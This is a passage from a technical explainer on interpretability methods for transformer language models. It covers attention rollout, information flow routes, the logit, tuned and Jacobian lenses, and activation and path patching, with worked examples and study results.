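"Rome" can reach the last position directly in layer 2 (0.05), through "is" (0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14), or in layer 1 (0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03). The total is 0.22, compared with 0.24 for "is" and 0.54 for "in". In layer 2, the raw weight on "is" was seven times the weight on "Rome", but after rollout the two are nearly equal.

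Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. Raw attention in the first layer had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these effects. The correlation fell to −0.11 by layer 3 and was 0.29 in layer 6. A drop after the first layer is what one would expect if mixing is the problem. Rollout had a correlation of 0.71 in layer 6.

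The verb task used a small model and was chosen because the important word is known. On a version of BERT tuned to classify sentiment, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout, so neither was much use. A variant called attention flow treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each token. It scored 0.70 on the verb task and 0.14 on sentiment, and the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the prompt's length.

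Rollout makes strong assumptions. It treats all heads as equally important, gives the residual stream half the weight, and ignores both the value vectors and the feed-forward sublayers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which still uses the method, therefore takes "information flow" to mean what the rollout matrices encode, not how the hidden states change. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in decoder-only models the causal mask biases rollout towards early tokens, and they suggest a correction. Sinks must make this bias worse, because rollout counts the full attention weight on the first token but ignores that token's short value vector.

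*AtMan* (2023) compared rollout on generative decoders with its own method, which manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a collection of questions about passages of text, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for the manipulation method. Abnar and Zuidema designed rollout for encoders and the test used an adaptation, so the size of the gap may overstate rollout's weakness. But part of the gap arises because rollout does not use the output distribution, so it would give the same result for the logit of "Italy" as for the logit of "the".

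### Information flow routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, also use a graph, but replace the raw attention weights with measured contributions. The nodes are the states in the grid, and the edges are the operations between them. For each state, the method computes how much every head adds to the residual stream at that position and combines the heads of a layer. It starts from the prediction, works down, and keeps only the most important nodes and edges. These form a set of routes through particular layers and positions for one prompt.

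This deals with two of rollout's faults, since a sink with a short value vector gets little credit and the heads no longer count equally. It also requires only one run of the model, whereas causal patching needs a second, matched prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024) used both the routes and a form of patching to compare how language models process different languages, and reports that the two methods generally supported the same main findings. It also reports that the routes tend to include larger circuits and more generic components. This is a drawback when the aim is to find what separates "Rome" from "Paris", because a component that contributes heavily to every prompt will appear among the routes even if its contribution is the same for both cities.

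### Attention compared with causal effects

None of these calculations changes the model, so each has to be checked against an intervention. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison for three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters that answer questions about images. It tested whether sharply focused attention on the image goes with correct answers. Over 3,090 items, correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate regions attended to (95 percent confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 with the spread of the attention. A classifier trained on eleven attention features predicted correctness with 52 to 55 percent accuracy, close to chance.

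Masking the 30 percent of image patches with the most attention nevertheless lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. The two findings are compatible, because a model can attend to the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. The masking result alone does not show that attention weights rank patches by importance. That would require masking the same number of less attended patches and finding a clearly smaller drop in accuracy. Masking also removes a patch from the model altogether, so the drop does not show which layer used it. Attention knockout can show this, because it blocks attention between chosen positions only in chosen layers.

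## What do the logit lens and its successors show?

The logit lens is one way to find out what a state contains, which attention weights do not show. It applies the unembedding to a state from the middle of the network, whereas the model applies it only to the final state. This gives a score for every vocabulary token at whichever layer and position the researcher chooses.

### The logit lens

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, applying the unembedding early amounts to leaving out what the later layers add:

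```
model's logits at t = W_U · Norm( h(l,t) + [sum of what layers l+1 to L add at t] )
logit lens at (l,t) = W_U · Norm( h(l,t) )
```

W_U is the unembedding matrix. The readout after layer l is what the model would output at that position if every later layer added nothing. For example, if "Rome" has the top score after layer 60 for the prompt "The capital of Italy is", the normalised state at "is" already has a larger dot product with the unembedding vector for "Rome" than with any other token's.

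The architecture does not guarantee that the lens will give a sensible result at layer 60. nostalgebraist (2020), the pseudonymous author who introduced the method in the blog post *interpreting GPT*, points out that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while every layer first rotated its input in some arbitrary way. The states would hold the same information, but the lens would return nonsense. This is unlikely in practice, partly because each layer adds to its input, which makes it easiest to keep the same coordinates. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This favours gradual revision over many layers, because one change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total.

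nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. In the very early layers the top tokens were sometimes nonsense. Then came guesses with the right part of speech or register, and later better ones. After "an aut", the intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor" before the model settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", they favoured "million", and the model finally predicted a comma, though the text continues with "billion". In most cases the token that eventually won was already among the leading candidates by the middle layers.

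After a single layer, the lens distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. nostalgebraist first took this to mean that the model does not keep its inputs. Readers of the post objected that KL divergence is not a true distance and suggested measuring from the input instead. Measured that way, the change after the first layer was much smaller, and the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens.

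A copying test in the same post shows that information about a token can be present even when the lens gives that token a low score. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" in two successive sentences. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word first only in the very last layers. Some earlier state must have kept the word in a form that attention could copy.

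### Direct logit attribution

The same readout also works on a single component. Direct logit attribution calculates one term of the sum that makes up a logit, namely the part that comes directly from one head or feed-forward sublayer at the last position. For a logit difference in a model with RMSNorm, the contribution of a component with output c is

```
contribution = (u_Rome - u_Paris) · c / s
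```

where u_Rome and u_Paris are the two tokens' unembedding vectors, with the normalisation's learned scale folded in, and s is the divisor that the final normalisation uses on this prompt.

Suppose a four-layer model produces these invented contributions at the last position of the Italy prompt:

| | Direct contribution to "Rome" minus "Paris" | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
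| Layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Layer 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Layer 3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Layer 4 | −0.5 | 2.0 |

The logit lens shows this running total after each layer, except that it divides by the size of the state at that layer instead of the size of the final state. Attribution gives nearly all the credit to layer 3. But suppose a head in layer 2 copied information about the country to the last position, in a direction unrelated to the vectors for either city, and the feed-forward sublayer of layer 3 used it to produce "Rome". Layer 3 could not have done this without layer 2, yet layer 2's direct contribution is zero. Components at the "Italy" position have no term in the total. The method therefore identifies the components that write the answer into the last state, but it can miss the ones that supplied the information for it.

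### Why early readouts fail

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but much less well on several later models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no interpretable predictions in GPT-Neo 2.7B before layer 21, even with a variant of the lens that retains the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

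They also measured whether the lens systematically favours some tokens, by averaging its predictions over a large sample of text and comparing them with the averages of the model's final output. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

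The lens fails partly because it replaces the later layers' additions with zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, the model can come to depend on it, and a state without it is unlike anything the unembedding normally receives. The lens also fails because the coordinates change from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance of the states' entries at different layers of Pythia 12B and found that it grew less similar the further apart the layers were. A few entries also had very large variance at some layers but not at others. An early state may therefore represent "Rome" in a direction very different from the unembedding's vector for "Rome".

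### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with an affine map, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a fixed vector:

```
tuned lens at (l,t) = W_U · Norm( A[l] · h(l,t) + b[l] )
```

Each layer has its own A and b. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts A and b to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution at the same position. Every map starts as the identity, so the tuned lens is initially identical to the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

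On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth, and far less bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, and maps trained on LLaMA worked about as well on Vicuna as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

One objection to a learned map is that it may supply information the state lacks. The fixed vector b can encode which tokens are common, regardless of the prompt. The matrix A can learn to do part of what the later layers usually do with a state. For example, if a state contains "Mars" and the model later computes "red" from it, the map may learn to convert "Mars" to "red" before any layer has computed the colour.

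Belrose and colleagues trained their lens to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model doesn't know. The lens may still learn to predict what the later layers will compute.

Their main reply consists of two causal tests. In the first, they searched for the directions in a state whose removal most changes the lens's output, choosing each at right angles to those already found. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average value in the data. They then removed each direction from the model's own states and measured the change in the model's final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens's output but barely affected the model's. In the second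 test, on Pythia 160M, they replaced the part of a state along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from another text. The lens's output and the model's output tended to shift in similar ways. The match was better at later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These tests are good evidence that the lens depends on directions the model uses. They don't show that a layer has already computed the lens's top token, since a direction for "Mars" would pass both tests even if the lens decoded it as "red".

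Later evidence supports both parts of the objection. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity, and nearly all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the fixed vector, which is the same for every prompt. In later layers, the tuned lens tended to skip intermediate steps. On a question with "Mars" as the intermediate step and "red" as the answer, it gave "red" from 38 percent of the way through the network. Low perplexity at an early layer therefore does not show that the layer's state contains much information about the next token.

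### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replace the trained map with one computed from derivatives. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives, for a small change in each entry of one vector, the resulting change in each entry of another. Their Jacobian lens uses the average effect of a state on the final states at its own position and all later ones:

```
J[l] = average of ∂h(L,t') / ∂h(l,t)
       over prompts, positions t, and positions t' ≥ t

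Jacobian lens at (l,t) = softmax( W_U · Norm( J[l] · h(l,t) ) )
```

If J[l] is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Each layer has one matrix, with as many rows and columns as the state has entries, and researchers compute it once for each model.

To estimate it, Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, sampled from text similar to the training data. For each entry of the final state, they summed that entry over all positions and computed the derivative of the sum with respect to the states at every layer, which gives one row of every layer's matrix. They averaged the rows over positions and then over prompts. They usually stopped one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. More prompts helped only modestly, and even an estimate from 10 prompts was better than the other two lenses at finding intermediate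 steps.

Averaging the derivative over many contexts mainly preserves the model's general tendency to output a word when its state contains the concept. A derivative on a single prompt mixes this tendency with the concept's particular role in that prompt.

Derivatives also avoid much of the skipping ahead. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A fitted map estimates the final state from the present one, so it includes the effect of the computation in between. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off that computation.

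A simplified example shows how a trained map and an averaged Jacobian can differ. Suppose one entry x of a state is 1 when the text is about Mars, at one token in a thousand, and 0 otherwise. A later neuron adds 4 × max(0, x − 0.5) to the logit of "red". Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises this logit by 2, so a straight line fitted to the data has a slope of 2, and a trained map would decode x as "red". The derivative is 4 at the rare tokens where x is 1 and zero everywhere else, so its average is only 0.004. The residual stream also carries x itself to later layers, with a derivative of 1 at every token, so the averaged Jacobian decodes x as "Mars". Averaging doesn't remove every later computation, because one that is active in most contexts would survive it.

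Including later positions changes what the lens can detect at a source position. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about the player at "Jordan", before the text mentions sport. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan", so the logit lens is unlikely to rank it highly there, but it is likely to appear later in the text. Nanda notes that when the Jacobian covers only one position, the lens does only mildly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests, and he attributes most of the full lens's advantage to the later positions. The lens is correspondingly poor at predicting the immediate next token, and through most of the network its distribution is further from the model's output than the logit lens's is.

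### Three bands of layers

Most of the results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38 percent of the way through. Four measurements, all taken from the lens, divide the network in roughly the same places:

| | First third, up to about layer 38 | Middle, about 38 to 92 | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
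| Agreement of top lens tokens with the model's next token | near zero for most of the band | rises slowly | rises steeply |
| How sharply the readout peaks on a few tokens | hardly at all | sharply | less sharply |
| Same top token at neighbouring positions | about as often as chance | much more often than chance | falls back towards chance |
| Share of the state's dimensions that the lens vectors span | small | large | larger still |

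The readouts are mostly noise in the first band of layers. In the middle layers, they are often words for things that appear in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained the word "crookedly". Partway through that word, the readout was "orange" in the middle layers and "edly", the piece of text the model was about to produce, in the last layers.

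An arithmetic problem shows the order of steps inside the middle band. Claude Opus 4.5 received "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. None of these numbers ranked highly in the first third of the network. At the last position, 21 rose to first place at about layer 71 and 42 about eight layers later, while 49 did so only in the final layers.

The noisy first third is harder to interpret. The early layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or they may contain such content but the averaged Jacobian fails to read it across so many intervening layers. Gurnee and colleagues leave both possibilities open. All four measurements come from the lens, so their agreement cannot show which explanation is correct.

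One experiment suggests that something changes in the model itself near layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues added it to the paper after the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache proposed a test of this kind in their part of the commentary. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually varied the proportions. They then measured, without any lens, where the state at that position lay between its values for the two unmixed embeddings. In early layers, the state moved smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's value or the other's and switched abruptly between them. But in the same experiment, when the input was unambiguous, the lens began to show the country after only a few layers, so the early states do contain readable content, at least about the token at their own position.

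Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form that the lens can partly decode. He is less sure of the paper's finer structural claims, including the layer bands, and suspects that some may not hold in other models. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he computed a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, from 25 prompts of 128 tokens. He reports that they replicated the core findings. In a new, preliminary result, the lens showed Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, and these seemed to affect how the model processed the sentence. The replication matters because outsiders cannot examine Claude's states, but it does not by itself confirm that the bands begin and end at the same depths in other models.

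### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. They counted the concept as found if it ranked among a lens's top tokens at any layer. The tuned lens came last, and the Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for tasks such as arithmetic, rhyme and text with typos.

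The logit lens is better than this ranking might suggest. On the Mars question it also gave "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea", where the Jacobian lens gave "color". The two lenses' readouts become more similar from about layer 62, and all three lenses agree in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as very useful in practice. The comparison suggests that a logit lens result from the upper layers deserves some trust, but that failing to find information with it in lower layers is very weak evidence that the information is absent.

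All three lenses can read out only single tokens. On a question that depends on photosynthesis, the closest readout from the Jacobian lens was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this by building a vector for each of about 12,700 words from passages in which that word would come next. These vectors could produce the readout "photosynthesis", but they sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. A list of tokens also leaves out how the concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. Some readouts in the middle layers make no sense, and the paper gives no estimate of how often this happens.

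The lens can also describe only a small part of a state. Gurnee and colleagues approximated states in the middle band by adding up a limited number of lens vectors, typically about 25. After subtracting what the same number of random vectors would explain, the sums accounted for at most 10 percent of the states' variance.

Another approach is to have the model describe the state in words. In Patchscopes, researchers copy a state into a different prompt, which asks the model to repeat or explain what stands at that position, and read the text it generates, which can include whole phrases. Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that generate free text take more compute and may produce descriptions that have no basis in the state. The objection to the tuned lens applies here too, because the model's later layers process the copied state and may compute something that it did not yet contain.

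Agreement between two readout methods is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Natural language autoencoders, for example, are trained to describe a state in words from which a second model can reconstruct it. Nanda expects them to agree with the Jacobian lens partly because both methods rely on the structure of the model's embedding space. He still thinks their agreement lends each some support.

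### From readout to use

Even a correct readout shows only that information is decodable. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues edited states along the lens's own directions. For each token, the lens has a vector at each layer, which is a row of the matrix W_U · J[l]. To exchange one concept for another, they put the vectors of the two tokens side by side in a matrix V and computed

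```
c     = V⁺ · h                  (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V)
h_new = h + V · ( swap(c) - c )
```

The two numbers in c give the amount of each concept in the state, and swap(c) exchanges them. The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers showed "spider", and the model answered "8". Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 70 percent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

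One alternative explanation is that the vector for "spider" already contains part of the vector for "8", so the swap changes the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by comparing swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only by changing the answer directly, both swaps should take effect at the same layers. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent of the network's depth. However, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some of the prompts that Nanda examined in Qwen, so this evidence may not rule out the alternative explanation for every question.

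They also tested whether the lens identifies the part of a state that affects the answer. For each of 90 two-step questions, they averaged the states from other prompts that implied the same intermediate concept, to get a vector for the concept without using the lens. They split this vector into a part built from 25 lens vectors, which accounted for 10 to 15 percent of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, the rate fell to 6 percent. The model evidently relied on the content that the lens could read to answer these questions.

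Gurnee and colleagues gave the model several tasks on passages in a language such as Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in every task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. For that next-token prediction, the lens showed information at a position and depth where changing it made no difference. The experiment covered only eight passages, but the contrast between tasks was sharp.

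Conversely, a lens can fail to show information that determines the next token. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some count of the characters. Yet no number appeared in the readouts, and swapping the lens vectors that correspond to numbers did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered correctly, numbers appeared in the readouts, and the same swap changed its answer.

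Belrose and colleagues had found a related mismatch between models' intermediate and final answers. They gave models example questions with wrong answers, followed by a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the final answers were no better than chance, but answers read from an earlier layer with the tuned lens were more accurate.

Because lens vectors are noisy estimates, an edit along one may remove only part of a concept and disturb something else. Nanda expects this noise to do more harm in interventions than in readouts. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in statements about countries, the answer changed as intended in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps at normal strength never worked for relations between numbers. The model may process small numbers elsewhere, or its representation of them may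 not match the lens vectors.

Many of the swaps also covered every position and a wide range of layers, so they do not show which layer mattered. One experiment tested narrower ranges of layers, using prompts that implied a concept without naming it, as croissants and the Louvre imply France. In one condition the model had to name the country, and in the other it had to name a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both conditions. Removing it between layers 38 and 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name France when it was supposed to, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. Only the interventions revealed that the same word in the readout had different roles at different depths.

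## How does causal patching test a claim about a layer?

Activation patching runs a model on one prompt but replaces some of its activations with the corresponding activations from a run on another prompt. If the output moves towards the other prompt's answer, the patched activations held information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the later layers used it. Attention weights and lenses cannot show that the model uses information, because they leave the computation unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among the method's other names.

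### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the answer to "The capital of Italy is" still depends on the state at "Italy" after layer 4 of an eight-layer model. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a counterfactual prompt that has the same number of tokens and differs only in the detail under test, here "The capital of France is".
2. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save its states.
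3. Run the model on the original prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the original prompt again, but after layer 4 overwrite the state at position 4 with the saved state from the France run. Layers 5 to 8 then compute as usual.
5. Compare the output with the outputs of the two unpatched runs.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". Suppose it is +4 in the Italy run, −3 in the France run and −1.25 in the patched run. Then

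```
share transferred = (original - patched) / (original - counterfactual)
                  = (4 - (-1.25)) / (4 - (-3))
                  = 5.25 / 7
                  = 75%
```

A share of 0 percent means the patch changed nothing, and 100 percent means the logit difference equals that of the France run. In this example, the difference is now negative, so the model has also switched its answer to "Paris". The 75 percent is a share of the gap in logits, so it doesn't mean that the state holds three quarters of the information about the country.

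Repeating the test at every layer and position shows how patching each state affects the output. Patching the states at "The", "capital" and "of" does nothing, because they come before the country and are identical in both runs. For Llama 3.1 405B, this leaves two positions with 127 states each, so one pair of prompts requires 254 reruns. Researchers usually average the results over many pairs.

A patch can detect only what differs between the prompts. Components that recognise a question about a capital city compute the same thing in both runs, so swapping Italy for France cannot reveal them. Patching from "The currency of Italy is" would be a better way to find them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while patching from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where it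 processes the language of the prompt.

### Restoring a run and breaking it

Researchers can patch in two directions. To test whether a state is sufficient for the right answer, they insert it from an intact run into a corrupted one and see whether the answer returns. To test whether the state is necessary, they replace it in an intact run with its corrupted version and see whether the answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda call these methods denoising and noising, and warn that they are not symmetric.

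Suppose components A and B both output 1 in the intact run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later component computes the answer from their outputs.

| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the intact run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | A = 1, B = 0: still no answer | A = 0, B = 1: the answer disappears |
| The answer needs either A or B | A = 1, B = 0: the answer returns | A = 0, B = 1: the answer survives |

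The results for B are the same. When the model needs both components, corrupting them one at a time identifies both, but restoring them one at a time identifies neither. When either component is enough, only restoring identifies them. Self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one, produces the second situation.

A patch without effect is therefore ambiguous. In the first row of the table, A holds relevant information, but restoring it changes nothing because B is still corrupted. This contradicts the claim in *PatchLens* (2026), which explains interpretability methods to non-experts, that an unchanged output means the relevant information was elsewhere.

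A successful restoration is also easy to misread. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting any part of this circuit destroys the answer. But if we restore one part at a time, only restoring the neuron brings the answer back, because its saved value was computed with everything below it intact.

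When the prompts are matched, patching in a France state removes the information about Italy and also adds information in favour of "Paris". In the earlier example with a logit difference of 3a + 5b, swapping state B from Rome to Paris changed the answer, but erasing the city from B did not. The swap would therefore make B look necessary even though the model can do without it. To test necessity strictly, the replacement should contain no information about any particular country. The average state over many countries is one candidate, but the model may never produce such a state itself.

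### Whole states, sublayers and paths

A whole-state patch replaces everything accumulated at one position up to one layer. It shows what information is available there, but not which layer supplied it. Patching only the attention output a(l,t) or the feed-forward output m(l,t) tests what one layer adds. If patching the last position after layer 4 has almost no effect, but patching it after layer 5 has a large effect, patching each of layer 5's two outputs separately can show which sublayer made the difference.

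Even a sublayer patch affects everything above it. Suppose patching either a head in layer 8 or a head in layer 9 changes the output. The lower head may act only through the upper one. Or it may act on the logits directly, while the upper head amplifies or dampens its signal. Ordinary patching can't distinguish these cases, but path patching can, because it lets the change reach only a chosen receiver.

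*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used this method to study how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers first saved the activations for the original prompt and an altered one. They then reran the original prompt, replacing one head's output with its output from the altered prompt and holding every other attention head at its original output, and saved the resulting value at a chosen receiver. Finally, they ran the original prompt again with only the receiver's value replaced by the saved one. The feed-forward sublayers were not held fixed in the first rerun, so a "direct" path between two heads could still pass through them. If the receiver is the final state, the test measures the head's effect on the logits that does not pass through other heads. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*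 (2023) presents path patching as a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour is located.

The number of tests grows quickly with the level of detail. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, or about 130 million pairs of heads. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes attribution patching, an approximation that takes less compute. It uses gradients to estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is linear, so it can be wrong where a real patch would switch something on or off. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole states, moving on to smaller components, and using path patching last.

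Some studies patch several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared such windows with single layers in GPT-2 XL by patching feed-forward outputs on factual prompts. Single-layer patching produced only a weak peak. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the highest joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers separately. The layers in a window may together produce an effect that none produces alone, and patching them all also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them. A peak from a ten-layer window is therefore evidence about the ten layers jointly.

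### The pattern every whole-state patch must show

The architecture fixes part of the map of effects in advance. The table gives invented results for the eight-layer model, each expressed as a share of the gap transferred.

| State replaced | At "Italy" | At "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 100% | 0% |
| After layer 2 | 98% | 0% |
| After layer 4 | 75% | 8% |
| After layer 5 | 30% | 50% |
| After layer 6 | 5% | 93% |
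| After layer 8 | 0% | 100% |

The top and bottom rows would be the same for any decoder-only transformer, even one with random weights, as long as the two prompts differ in one token and give different outputs. Replacing the embedding of "Italy" with that of "France" turns one prompt into the other, so the effect is 100 percent. The final state at "Italy" cannot affect the prediction, so its effect is zero. At the last position, replacing the embedding of "is" has no effect because it is the same in both runs, while replacing the final state has an effect of 100 percent because that state alone determines the output. Finding that late layers at the last position have the largest effect is therefore not a discovery.

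The experiment can show the depth at which each column changes. The fall at "Italy" shows where the later layers stop depending on that position, and the rise at "is" shows where the last position has enough information to determine the answer without it. In the invented model, both changes happen mainly in layers 5 and 6, so attention in those layers probably moves most of the information about the country.

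The two effects in a row don't have to add up to 100 percent. Patching both positions at once transfers the whole gap, because the states differ only there. But after layer 5 the separate effects add up to only 80 percent, so the later layers respond more strongly when the two states agree. If either state alone were enough to produce the answer, the sum would be above 100 percent.

In longer prompts, the information can also be held at intermediate positions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether German texts were written by humans or by AI, placing the question after each text. He compared models before and after post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant, and patched states from one version into the other on the same prompt. In two models with saved intermediate versions, patching states from the middle layers onward transferred the change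 in answers when the states came from positions after the text, but not when they came from the text itself. By that depth, whatever the text positions contributed to the change had apparently moved to the question or the last position.

### Noise or a matched prompt

Early patching work on factual recall corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, typically with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This avoids the need for a carefully matched second prompt, but it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training.

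Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name with adding noise on the Mary and John task. Late in GPT-2 Small, certain heads attend from the last position to the name that should come next and copy it. On intact prompts, three of these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the heads attended to the new correct name in much the same way. When they added noise to that token instead, the two names received weights of 0.26 and 0.21, so the heads no longer clearly attended to one name over the other. Restoring the values of the earlier heads that guide these heads recovered the full logit difference after a name swap, but only 49 percent of it after noise. The noise had evidently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

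The choice between noise and matched prompts also affects conclusions about layers. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of feed-forward outputs around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with matched prompts. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, matched prompts gave the sharper peak, so Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that noise always exaggerates. They recommend matched prompts where possible and noise where no suitable substitute has the same number of tokens.

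### The choice of metric

A patch can move the logit difference towards the counterfactual without transferring any information. If a patch destroys everything about the country and leaves "Rome" and "Paris" with equal logits, the difference falls from 4 to 0 and the formula gives 4/7, or 57 percent, although nothing about France has reached the output. The patched value of −1.25 is more convincing because just making the logits equal would not make the model prefer "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also looking at the separate logits to see whether the new answer's logit rose or the old one's fell.

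They still trust the logit difference most. Sublayers add to the residual stream, so each contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference, and the effect of any component that raises both candidates equally cancels out. Changes in probability depend heavily on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Probabilities also can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head known to work against the right name therefore went undetected when they measured probability, but it showed up in the logit difference.

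Accuracy is an even coarser measure. A patch that lowers the difference from 4 to 0.5 transfers half the gap, but accuracy stays the same because the model still answers "Rome". If three components each contribute this way, accuracy may reflect only the one that finally changes the answer. But accuracy is the right measure for checking whether a complete explanation reproduces the model's answers.

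### States the model never produces

A whole-state patch inserts a state that the model computed, but into a context where that state would not occur. After a patch at "is", the last position may encode France while the later layers still attend to a state that encodes Italy, a combination that no ordinary prompt produces. Replacing a state with zeros is usually worse, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, names zeroing as a source of unnatural states.

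The most disputed cases arise when researchers replace only part of a state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that many kinds of patching, including that of single neurons, amount to replacing a vector's component along chosen directions. For one direction v of length 1, the patch is

```
h_new = h + ( v · h' - v · h ) × v
```

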